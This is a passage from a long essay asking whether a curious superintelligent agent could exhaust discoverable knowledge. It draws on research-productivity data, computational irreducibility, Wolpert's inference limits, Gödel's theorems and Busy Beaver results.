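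Some evidence on modern research fits this pattern. Horgan cites a 2023 study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which found that papers and patents were becoming less likely to break with earlier work. The study measured how often later papers cited a work without also citing the work it built on. The average fell over several decades, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. Rescher's law predicts about the same result if effort grows exponentially.

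The best-known economic evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues. They define research productivity as the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of researchers trying to improve it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

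The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years on average. At that rate, the number of researchers would have to grow about tenfold every 43 years to keep economic growth steady.

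These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. A chip in the early 1970s had a few thousand transistors, so doubling the number added only a few thousand, whereas a recent doubling added billions. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher would now be achieving far more than in 1971. Neither the percentage increase nor the number of transistors added is a count of the laws of nature discovered.

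In *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson predicts that most useful discoveries will come early in a long future, so our distant descendants will already know almost everything worth knowing. He also calculates that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years, which seems impossible with the roughly 10<sup>70</sup> atoms in our galaxy. The calculation is about wealth, but it also means that technology can't keep increasing wealth at that rate. A million years is very short compared with the time an agent might last.

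Hanson's prediction leaves some room for curiosity, because a curious agent also wants to know useless things. The search for new laws might continue long after it had stopped improving engineering. Bryan Caplan replied to Hanson by pointing to art, but new art would not supply new laws of nature.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how rising costs would limit even a very powerful agent. Suppose the agent makes discoveries in equal steps. The first costs 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and each later step costs ten times as much as the one before. The first n steps together cost

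10<sup>20</sup> × (1 + 10 + 10<sup>2</sup> + … + 10<sup>n−1</sup>) = 10<sup>20</sup> × (10<sup>n</sup> − 1)/9.

The first 100 steps require about 1.1 × 10<sup>119</sup> operations, and the 101st alone would require 10<sup>120</sup>. An agent limited to 10<sup>120</sup> operations could therefore take exactly 100 steps. With ten times as many operations, it could take only one more.

The agent would finish the early steps quickly, but later ones would take much longer. If it worked at a constant speed and finished the first step in a day, it would finish five steps in about 30 years. The next eight would take three billion years. A faster agent would finish each step sooner, but the later steps would still take much longer than the early ones unless its speed kept growing.

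The result depends heavily on how fast the resources needed for each step grow. The agent could take 332 steps if each needed only twice as much as the last, and about 2,400 if each needed 10 percent more. If the amount needed grew only as the square of the step's number, the agent could take about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> steps. No one has measured how the resources needed to find laws will grow over such a range, so the illustration can't show how many discoveries a real agent would make.

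In the illustration, the agent reaches termination because it lacks the resources to make the next discovery, even though there are still laws to find and it is still interested in them. Before that, it may spend billions of years on one problem without finding a new law, but this isn't yet stasis if the agent is still making progress towards a solution or learning about other things.

### From human research to a superintelligent agent

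Human research is only a partial guide to what to expect from such an agent. One reason human research slows down may be that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Researchers then train for longer and specialise more narrowly, which makes it harder to connect distant fields. An agent that could copy what it knew into new minds would avoid most of these difficulties. It could also avoid some of the institutional problems that Horgan describes, such as exaggerating results to win funding.

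The agent might also find a method that made later discoveries easier. Human researchers have done this many times, for example by inventing the computer, but Bloom and colleagues still found that research productivity fell while computers spread. However, their data cover less than a century of human research, and can't show what happens when the researchers' minds improve.

Research could also get harder for other reasons, which would affect any agent. If researchers make the easiest discoveries first, the ones that remain are harder on average for a superintelligent agent too, although it may find all of them easier than humans do. The agent would also need experiments. It could choose them better and learn more from each result, but if the predictions of two theories differed only at very high energies or in the fiftieth decimal place, it would still have to reach those energies or measure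 that digit to tell which theory was true.

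## What would be left to learn once the laws were known

An agent that knew every fundamental law could still be ignorant of most of what those laws lead to. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same few laws, but denied that someone who knows them can therefore reconstruct the universe from them. His clearest case is superconductivity, in which some metals lose all electrical resistance when they get cold enough. By his account, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did.

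Large collections of particles can behave in ways that small ones don't, so their behavior can be hard to explain even when the laws are known. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. The nitrogen slips between the hydrogens through a quantum effect called tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times per second. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips a tenth as often, and nobody has seen a still heavier one flip. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip, and those that living things make all twist the same way. The same laws govern all of these molecules and treat left and right alike, so a physicist who had studied only ammonia might never expect a molecule to stay left- or right-handed.

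Anderson concluded that each level of complexity, from many-particle physics up to psychology, needs new concepts, and that finding them is as fundamental as particle physics. Horgan would disagree that it is as fundamental, because he ranks discoveries by how widely they apply, and a theory of superconductors applies only to superconductors. On either view, an agent that knew only the laws would learn something new by finding these concepts.

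The 30-year delay reflects how fast human physicists work, and the agent might need only an afternoon. It might also try simulating the metal instead of deriving the result. An ordinary computer tracking the exact quantum state of 300 two-state particles would generally need 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, more than the number of bits that Lloyd estimates all the matter in the visible universe could register. A quantum computer could simulate the same particles with about 300 qubits. But a simulation, like an experiment, would only show that the resistance vanishes, and the agent would still have to discover why.

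### Computational irreducibility

Working out what a law implies is easy when there is a shortcut. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) gives the example of bacteria that split in two every generation. Someone who starts with one bacterium and counts each new one separately needs more than a billion additions to reach generation 30. Doubling the total each generation takes 30 steps, and calculating 2<sup>30</sup> by repeated squaring takes fewer than ten.

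A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, meaning that no method of finding its outcome is much shorter than running it. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea using elementary cellular automata, the same rows of on-off cells that Adams and colleagues used in their experiments. Under rule 250, a cell is on at the next step if at least one of its two neighbours is on now. A single on cell then grows into a chessboard pattern, which can be predicted without running the rule. After a billion steps, for example, the cells that are on are those at an even distance from the start, up to a billion cells away.

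Rule 110 is almost as simple. A cell that is on stays on unless both its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if its right-hand neighbour is on. Yet it produces both regular and irregular patterns, and nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting them. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, given the right starting row, can carry out any computation a computer can. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore be a shortcut for computation in general.

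A complicated appearance doesn't prove that a process is irreducible. In the cellular automaton rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. The patterns look intricate, but after 1,024 steps a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was on at the start. This shortcut works for any starting row and any power of 2 steps. An agent could run rule 90 for years before noticing the shortcut. Wolfram Science, the online edition of Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, reports one class of systems that look complicated but have shortcuts. Wolfram suspects such systems are very rare.

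Wolfram thinks that computational irreducibility is common in nature, but Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that he neither proves this nor defines irreducibility precisely. Wolfram's argument depends on a conjecture that every process that doesn't settle down or oscillate can perform any computation, which researchers have shown for only a few automata. Even if the conjecture is true, Tabatabaei Ghomi argues, it rules out only a single method that predicts every case exactly. The agent could still have many methods that each cover a broad range of cases, and it could often make approximate predictions.

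In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram describes a small test of approximate prediction. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide, then had it continue new ones. It usually got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only roughly right. The network had only about 800,000 parameters, so its errors are weak evidence of what a superintelligent agent could predict.

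### Pockets of reducibility

Irreducibility alone would not keep a curious agent interested for long. If it had to compute a billion rows of rule 110 to learn the state of one cell, it would gain a new fact, but perhaps no more insight than from a screen of static. It would learn more from a regularity that applied to many cells.

Wolfram argues that there will always be more of these regularities to find, because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of the system that an agent can predict without following every step. Rule 110 has such a pocket wherever a few small structures are far apart, and Wolfram Science explains that an agent can then skip ahead a limited number of steps. Physicists use another when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Wolfram regards science as the search for such pockets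 and concludes that it will never end.

Wolfram's conclusion that there are infinitely many pockets of reducibility would help a curious agent only if infinitely many of them each taught it something different. In the cellular automaton rule 110, for example, no influence travels faster than one cell per step, so two patches 100 cells apart develop independently for about 50 steps, patches 102 cells apart for about 51, and so on. This gives infinitely many true shortcuts, but an agent that understood one would learn nothing new from the others.

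Once the laws are known, infinitely many questions about what a system will do can remain only if the system is infinite or runs forever. A ring of ten two-state cells has 1,024 states, so an agent could look up everything the ring will ever do in a table listing what follows each state. *Origin Gaps and the Eternal Sunshine of the Second-Order Pendulum* (2017) raises the same difficulty for arguments based on Gödel's theorem, which usually need an infinity, whereas only finitely many things will ever happen on Earth. A table for a large finite system could be far too big to build, though.

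Even in an infinite system, a finite agent could find only finitely many pockets of computational reducibility, just as it could find only finitely many laws of nature. Wolfram says in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that no finite brain could explore all possible abstractions. An endless supply of pockets would mean only that the agent ran out of resources before it ran out of pockets.

### The Game of Life on a small grid

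McCarthy's imaginary physicists lived on a Game of Life grid large enough to contain computers. A grid of 20 by 20 cells is far too small for that, but it already has more cases than the agent could ever check one by one. Under the game's rules, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. A cell that is off switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

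Each of the 400 cells can start on or off, so there are 2<sup>400</sup> starting positions, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. That is more than the number of operations the agent can perform, so it could know all of the grid's laws and still never run most of the positions.

But the agent might not need to run them all. Suppose the grid's edges wrap around, so that the top row borders the bottom row and the left column borders the right. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a position then changes its future only in the same way. There are 400 possible shifts and 8 combinations of rotation and reflection, so running one position can show what happens to up to 3,200.

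The agent could also prove things about the grid without running any position, such as that some positions can appear only at the start.

1. Divide the grid into 16 blocks of 5 by 5 cells. Take a position with an empty block, and switch on the cell at the block's centre.
2. At the next step, this cell switches off because it has no neighbours that are on. It doesn't switch anything else on, because each cell next to it has only one neighbour that is on.
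3. The two positions therefore lead to the same next position. The number of possible next positions is at most (2<sup>25</sup> − 1)<sup>16</sup>, because the two versions of each block count as one.
4. That is less than 2<sup>400</sup> by about 2<sup>379</sup>. More than 10<sup>114</sup> positions can therefore never arise from an earlier one.

Suppose a stronger theorem showed that all but one in a billion positions end as a few familiar shapes that either stay still or blink. The agent would then have little reason to run a typical position. Most positions have no description much shorter than 400 bits, but the agent wouldn't need to describe a position to know what kind of ending to expect.

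The theorem would still leave about 2.6 × 10<sup>111</sup> exceptions. Further theorems might cover nearly all of those, but the agent might also want to know which position takes longest to settle, and it couldn't learn this from a theorem about typical positions. Without a shortcut, it might run out of energy before finding the answer. How long the agent stays interested in the grid therefore depends less on the number of positions than on how many different insights it needs to understand them.

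### Why an agent can't fully describe its own universe

The agent can look at the Game of Life from outside, but it is part of the universe it wants to understand. This limits what it can know, regardless of how hard the laws are to apply.

A universe of 5 bits has 32 possible states. If 3 of those bits are the agent's memory, the memory has only 8 possible states, so it can't hold a different record for each state of the universe. On average, each memory state is compatible with four states of the universe. For a universe of N bits with a memory of M bits, the average is 2<sup>N−M</sup>.

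The agent could still know everything outside itself if its memory were large enough. In the 5-bit universe, it could copy both outside bits and have one bit left over, but it couldn't also store a copy of its own three bits. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* credits Breuer with showing that no observer can distinguish all of its own states. A second observer might be able to distinguish them, but it couldn't distinguish all of its own. According to a result quoted in *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020), this kind of limit applies to both classical and quantum systems.

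The counting argument assumes that all the universe's states are possible and that the memory can't use a shorter description. If the universe began in a simple state and followed a deterministic law, a short program might generate its entire history, including the agent, and the agent could store that program. But to learn the universe's state at a later time, the agent might have to run the program, and *Physical unknowables* quotes an argument that no universe can contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe does.

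The agent could never finish a complete diary, because writing each entry would be a new event to record. *Physical unknowables* mentions the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who falls further behind in his autobiography the more he writes.

### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proves a limit that applies to prediction, observation and memory. He writes u for any one complete history that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* consists of two functions of u. The setup, X(u), specifies how the device is configured and which question it is answering. The conclusion, Y(u), is either yes or no.

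Let Γ(u) be something the device might be used to find out, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ of Γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup.

Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes/no fact it can't infer. One such fact, Γ, is the opposite of whatever the device concludes. To answer "Is Γ yes?" correctly, the device would have to conclude yes exactly when it concluded no. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, nor would having the right answer programmed in. The same reasoning shows that no device can infer its own conclusion.

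Two devices also can't infer each other if the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. If they could, one could guarantee that its conclusion matched the other's while the other guaranteed that its conclusion was different, and both guarantees can't hold. At least one of two such agents therefore has no guaranteed way to predict the other's answers. Wolpert also considers a stronger form of inference, in which one device can reproduce another's conclusion for every possible setup. He proves that no two devices can do this to each other, even if their setups are not independent.

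These results don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular laws. They assume that the device is part of the universe it makes inferences about, and they require its answers to be correct in every history with the chosen setup. Wolpert says the limits often don't matter, because people usually want a device to infer particular things. For any single fact, some device can infer it, and one device might even infer the fact that defeats another.

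The agent could also find out the answer later. If it says no when asked whether its present answer is no, it can look back a moment later and see that the correct answer was yes. It still could not correctly answer the same question about its new answer, but it might not find the question interesting the second time.

### Ignorance without discovery

An agent that can never know everything can still run out of new things to learn. If a library contains a locked cabinet that a reader can never open, she will never read every book in the library, but she will still run out of new ones once she finishes the books outside the cabinet. Wolpert's theorem and the counting argument show only that something will always remain unknown.

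In *Science with ASI*, Ibn Hamid says he believes that any mind, however intelligent, will always have harder and more interesting problems to work on because the universe is endlessly complex, though he admits he can't prove it. The information inside a cosmological horizon is limited, which is a reason to doubt that the part of the universe an agent could reach is endlessly complex. The agent might still have more problems than it could ever solve.

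Even an agent that knew the laws seems unable to learn everything. It could ask how every position on a 20 by 20 grid will end, or what its own present answer will be, and it could not answer every such question correctly. Its curiosity could still end, because it might stop caring about the answers.

Wolfram accepts part of this. He says that irreducibility guarantees new knowledge in principle, but that people may not care about knowledge too obscure to affect their decisions. He adds that irreducibility also guarantees surprises, which can make obscure knowledge matter. Surprises give an agent a good reason to keep paying attention to its surroundings, but a surprise can be important without teaching the agent a new kind of thing. An unexpected asteroid, for example, would matter a great deal even to an agent that already knew everything it wanted to know about asteroids.

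What counts as interesting also depends on the observer. Anderson suggests that an intelligent being made of gas might find an ordinary crystal more puzzling than superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction. Wolfram goes further and says there is no abstract standard of interest for an AI to discover. His example is alkanes, molecules made only of carbon and hydrogen, with no rings or double bonds. There are 159 possible alkanes with 11 carbon atoms, but at least 42 were missing from the chemical registries he combined. Chemists can draw all 159 but have had little reason to study them all. An agent could similarly lose interest in most Game of Life positions long before running them.

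## Whether mathematics gives a finite agent an endless supply of problems

An agent that had lost interest in its surroundings could still turn to mathematics, as McCarthy's imaginary physicists could. The usual reason for thinking that mathematics never runs out is a theorem Gödel published in 1931.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether an argument is a valid proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

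J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement of Gödel's first theorem shows that every consistent formal system containing a little arithmetic is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that seven simple axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication are enough. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent formal system with slightly more arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

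A short argument shows why the first theorem holds for any system that proves only true statements.

1. Suppose such a system were complete and could express statements about computer programs.
2. To find out whether a given program ever halts, list all the proofs in the system, shortest first.
3. Because the system is complete, the list must eventually include a proof that the program halts or a proof that it doesn't.
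4. This method would work for every program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

Under Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every truth can still be proved in some system. If a system leaves a statement undecided, the agent can add the statement as an axiom, and the new system proves it in one line. But the new system is also a formal system containing arithmetic, so it leaves other statements undecided. The agent could repeat this a million times and still have an incomplete system.

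Some branches of mathematics can be completed. A program can answer every question about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication, and Alfred Tarski found methods that do the same for elementary Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of real numbers.

In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, Gödel used his second incompleteness theorem to argue that mathematics is inexhaustible. Suppose a mathematician claims to see that certain axioms are true and contain all of mathematics. If she sees that they are true, she also sees that they are consistent, since truths can't contradict each other. But the theorem shows that the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so she knows some mathematics that they don't contain. She can add their consistency as a new axiom, but then the same reasoning applies to the larger system.

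In the lecture, Gödel also concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable (quoted in Barcsák, 2025, *The Ethics of Logic*). A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation such as x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup> = 3 has whole-number solutions.

An agent bound by the limits of computability is a machine in Gödel's sense, whether or not human minds are. If it proves only true statements, there are Diophantine equations that have no solution but that the agent will never prove unsolvable. Adding axioms doesn't help if a program chooses them, because one larger formal system would cover everything the agent ever proves. Facts learned from outside don't help either, because only a finite number could reach the agent, and a program could have them built in.

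### Sequences of ever stronger systems

In 1939 Turing studied how far one could get by repeatedly adding a system's consistency as an axiom. The sequence starts with a system F<sub>0</sub>. Adding the axiom that F<sub>0</sub> is consistent gives F<sub>1</sub>, and so on. Pooling the axioms of F<sub>0</sub>, F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub> and all the rest gives a single system, F<sub>ω</sub>, which is still incomplete, so the sequence continues with F<sub>ω+1</sub>. The subscripts are called ordinals, and mathematicians use them to keep counting past infinity.

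An agent could use F<sub>ω</sub> without passing through infinitely many stages, because a short program can list all its axioms. But the choice of program matters, because different programs can list the earlier stages in different ways.

Some mathematical statements say that every whole number has a certain property, where a computer can check the property for any one number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. Turing proved that every true statement of this kind has a proof at a stage labelled ω+1, just past the first infinite stage, but this doesn't give the agent a way to settle Goldbach's conjecture. Turing's proof chooses a different program for each statement, and that program lists the stages properly only if the statement is true. The agent would already have to know that the conjecture was true to know that its program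 listed the stages properly.

In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman took larger steps, adding axioms to the effect that whatever a system proves is true, rather than only that the system is consistent. These axioms add something because, by a theorem of Martin Löb, a system can prove "if A is provable in this system, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. Feferman showed that some sequences of this kind eventually prove every true statement of arithmetic. But no program can pick out all the legitimate sequences, so this doesn't give the agent a mechanical way to complete arithmetic either.

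### The Busy Beaver function

The Busy Beaver function gives a more concrete list of problems, one for each whole number. Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to argue that a mind would never run out of mathematics that needed new insights, and researchers have learned much more about it since.

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in 1962. It concerns Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The tape starts with a 0 in every square.

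Here is a machine with two states, A and B. It writes a 1 at every step. In state A, it moves right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1, then enters state B. In state B, it moves left and enters state A if it read a 0, and moves right and halts if it read a 1.

| Step | State | Symbol read | Move | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | right | 0010 |
| 2 | B | 0 | left | 0011 |
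| 3 | A | 1 | left | 0011 |
| 4 | B | 0 | left | 0111 |
| 5 | A | 0 | right | 1111 |
| 6 | B | 1 | right, then halt | 1111 |

The Busy Beaver function, S(n), is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can run before halting. S(2) = 6, so every two-state machine that halts does so within six steps.

No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it could also tell whether any machine with n states halts, by computing S(n) and running the machine for that many steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. As *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains, the same reasoning shows that S(n) grows faster than any function a program can compute.

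Mathematicians can still prove individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state problem "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a solution in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the record.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that an online collaboration announced in 2024. A five-state Turing machine has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule has 21 possibilities, so there are 21<sup>10</sup>, or about 16.7 trillion, machines. The collaboration reduced these to 181,385,789 by filling in a rule only when a machine first uses it and by skipping machines that differ only in unimportant ways.

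They had to establish whether each remaining machine halts, and the difficult part was proving that a machine doesn't. Most of their programs looked for a set of situations that includes the starting one, excludes every halting one, and that the machine can never leave. The set can include situations that never occur, which often makes it much easier to describe than the machine's real history.

All the general methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it enters a loop. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the whole argument. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that researchers finished translating the argument into Lean, a second proof assistant, in July 2026, and that an AI did much of the work.

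The five-state problem therefore contained over 181 million smaller problems but far fewer different insights. Most of those insights came from discovering the general methods and solving the 13 exceptions.

### Six states

The six-state value is still unknown. In December 2007, the best lower bound was about 2.6 × 10<sup>2,879</sup> steps. By 2022 it was a tower of powers of ten more than 15 levels high. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), carving a digit into every atom in the universe would barely begin to write out such a number. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor called mxdys set a new record, then broke it nine days later.

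The current lower bound is

S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10,

according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 means 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup>. To picture the bound, start with a tower of slightly more than eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third.

No agent could run the record-holding machine to the end, yet mxdys proved that it halts. So a human can sometimes prove the outcome of a process that is too long for any agent to complete.

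As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki counted 1,303 six-state machines that the main project had not shown either to halt or to run forever. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts is a problem that takes only a few lines to state. A sequence starts at 8, and each later number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2, rounded down if the result isn't whole. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

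If odd and even numbers come up about equally often, as they seem to, the machine almost certainly never halts, but nobody can prove it. An agent could therefore be almost certain that it never halts and still be curious about why. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult question about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a whole number, so solving it may take new ideas in number theory.

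### Machines beyond set theory

Some Busy Beaver values can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. One can build a Turing machine that lists every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does, because such a proof would also prove ZF's consistency.

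Suppose the machine has n states. If ZF could prove the value of S(n), it could also prove that the machine was still running after S(n) steps and therefore never halts. So ZF can't prove the value of S(n).

In 2016, Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* presented the first explicit machine of this general kind, which had 7,910 states and was based on a different statement that ZF can't settle. The record had fallen to 432 states by August 2025. Four improvements in October 2026, some found with help from AI, brought it to 215, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The wiki links to a computer-checked proof for the latest machine.

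An agent that accepted only ZF could therefore learn at most 214 values of the Busy Beaver function, and possibly far fewer, however long it lasted. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once conjectured that ZF can't prove the value for 20 states. After the six-state records of 2025, he wrote, in reply to a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, that he should probably lower that estimate.

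Stronger axioms would raise the limit but not remove it. Mathematicians sometimes add axioms stating that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Researchers have built a machine with 493 states that one of these stronger systems can't prove runs forever.

### What a finite agent could prove

A finite agent could find only finitely many theorems, however many exist, just as it could find only finitely many laws of nature. There are only finitely many proofs of any given length, and an agent limited to about 10<sup>120</sup> operations could write proofs totaling at most about that many symbols.

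A finite agent would run out of energy before it ran out of mathematical truths, and showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem. There are about 8 × 10<sup>139</sup> ordered pairs of 70-digit numbers, and multiplying each pair gives a true equation. The agent couldn't write down all these equations, but few of them would teach it anything, because anyone who can multiply can work out whichever one they want.

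Gödel's theorem rules out a single method that answers every question in arithmetic. Even in a logic where a program can answer every question, the program may need more time than a finite agent has.

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a simple logic about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. Its sentences can refer to the next number after a given one and to whether a number belongs to a set. A program can decide whether any given sentence in this logic is true. But Stockmeyer and Meyer proved, in a result first published in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis, that a circuit able to decide every sentence of up to 610 symbols would need at least 10<sup>125</sup> logic gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit wouldn't fit inside the known universe.

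Stockmeyer and Meyer's proof starts by counting. A circuit with n inputs, each 0 or 1, can receive 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. There are 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> ways to assign a yes or no to each combination, far more than there are small circuits, so some assignments need huge circuits. They showed that short sentences in their logic can describe one of these difficult assignments. A circuit that could decide all the sentences could also compute the assignment, so it must be huge too.

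A computer uses the same gates repeatedly, so it could be much smaller than the circuit. But giving each step of a computer's run its own gates turns the run into a circuit. For simple kinds of computer, this takes only modestly more gates than the run has steps. An agent with 10<sup>120</sup> operations would therefore probably have no method it could rely on for every sentence of 610 symbols.

A short proof might still settle a particular sentence that interests the agent, but the agent would have to find that proof without a reliable general method.

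### Why new ideas matter more than more steps

An agent could look for proofs by checking every possible string of symbols. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, 10<sup>120</sup> operations would let it check all strings of up to about 65 symbols. Doubling the agent's energy wouldn't let it finish the 66-symbol strings. Almost no interesting theorem has a formal proof that short, so the agent would need better ideas about where to look.

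New axioms can help even more, because moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. Gödel announced this effect, called speed-up, in 1936. His methods let mathematicians construct a statement about its own proofs. Let F be a consistent system containing arithmetic, and let S be the statement "S has no proof in F with fewer than 10<sup>120</sup> symbols."

1. Suppose S did have such a proof. Then S would be false, and F could prove it false by checking the proof. F would then prove both S and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.
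2. F is consistent, so S has no such proof. This is what S states, so S is true.
3. F can prove S by going through every string with fewer than 10<sup>120</sup> symbols and checking that none of them is a proof of S. But that proof would be unimaginably long, and by step 2 no proof in F can have fewer than 10<sup>120</sup> symbols.
4. If the agent adds the axiom that F is consistent, steps 1 and 2 become a proof of S. Written out formally, it might fill a small book.

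There is no computable limit on how much a new axiom can shorten proofs. Suppose F leaves some statement C undecided, and the agent adds C as an axiom. For any statement B, the stronger system can prove "C or B" almost immediately, because C is an axiom. F alone can prove "C or B" only if B follows from F together with "not C".

Suppose a program could calculate how much longer F's proofs might be. One could then decide whether B follows from F and "not C" by checking all of F's proofs up to that length. But F with "not C" added is a consistent system containing arithmetic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no program can decide what follows from such a system. So no program can calculate a limit on the savings.

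Statements like S and "C or B" are artificial, and the argument doesn't show that a new axiom would shorten the proofs an agent cares about. Goodstein's theorem is a more natural example of what a new idea can do. It concerns sequences that start with a number written using powers of 2, with the exponents also written using powers of 2. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for an extremely long time.

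Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. For the sequence that starts from 4, the number of steps has more than 121 million digits. An agent could never follow it to the end, but it could understand Goodstein's proof in a moment. The proof matches each term with an ordinal. These ordinals get smaller at every step, even while the terms grow, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever.

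In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches zero. An agent that used only these axioms could confirm that one sequence after another reaches zero, but it could never prove that they all do. More computing wouldn't help it find a proof, because it would need a new way of thinking about numbers.

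### Does physics have a Gödel's theorem?

Dyson hoped that physics would prove as inexhaustible as mathematics. He had in mind an expanding universe in which the number of visible galaxies eventually grows with the square of time. Distant galaxies would look smaller and smaller, but new ones would keep appearing in the gaps between them, so there would always be new events to observe and new worlds to explore.

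Dyson imagined an endless supply of new facts from galaxies that would keep coming into view. This supply would not depend on anything like Gödel's theorem, because nobody would have to show that existing laws left a question undecided. If dark energy is constant, however, the galaxies will disappear from view and the supply will end.

In his 2002 lecture *Gödel and the End of Physics*, Stephen Hawking said he no longer expected physicists to find an ultimate theory with a finite number of principles. He argued that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical questions are undecidable, some physical predictions may be too. He illustrated this with a version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which the problem is whether you can always divide an even number of wooden blocks into two piles, neither of which can be arranged in a rectangle. He added that physicists and their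 models are part of the universe they describe, much as Gödel's statement refers to itself. He was glad that the search for understanding would never end.

Like most arguments based on Gödel's theorem, this one depends on an infinity. For any particular number of blocks, someone could try every way of dividing them and find the answer. Only the general question about all even numbers might be undecidable.

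Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino make a stronger claim in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They treat a theory of quantum gravity as a formal system and infer from Gödel's theorem that it would leave some physical truths unprovable. They conclude that no purely computational theory of everything is possible, that physics also needs a non-computational kind of understanding, and that our universe can't be a computer simulation.

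The main objection is that a law can determine everything that happens even if nobody can prove everything that follows from it. McCarthy's physicists could know the complete rule of the Game of Life, but no method could determine, for every pattern on an infinite grid, whether it will eventually die out. If a pattern lasts forever and they can't prove it, its cells still follow the same rule.

The same distinction answers the claim about simulations. A computer running the Game of Life only has to calculate the next step, not work out which patterns will last forever.

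Incompleteness therefore gives an agent no reason to expect more laws of nature, but it does mean that known laws can raise mathematical questions that the agent's current axioms can't settle. To answer them, the agent would need new mathematical ideas, and another experiment might not help.

### Large supply, uncertain interest

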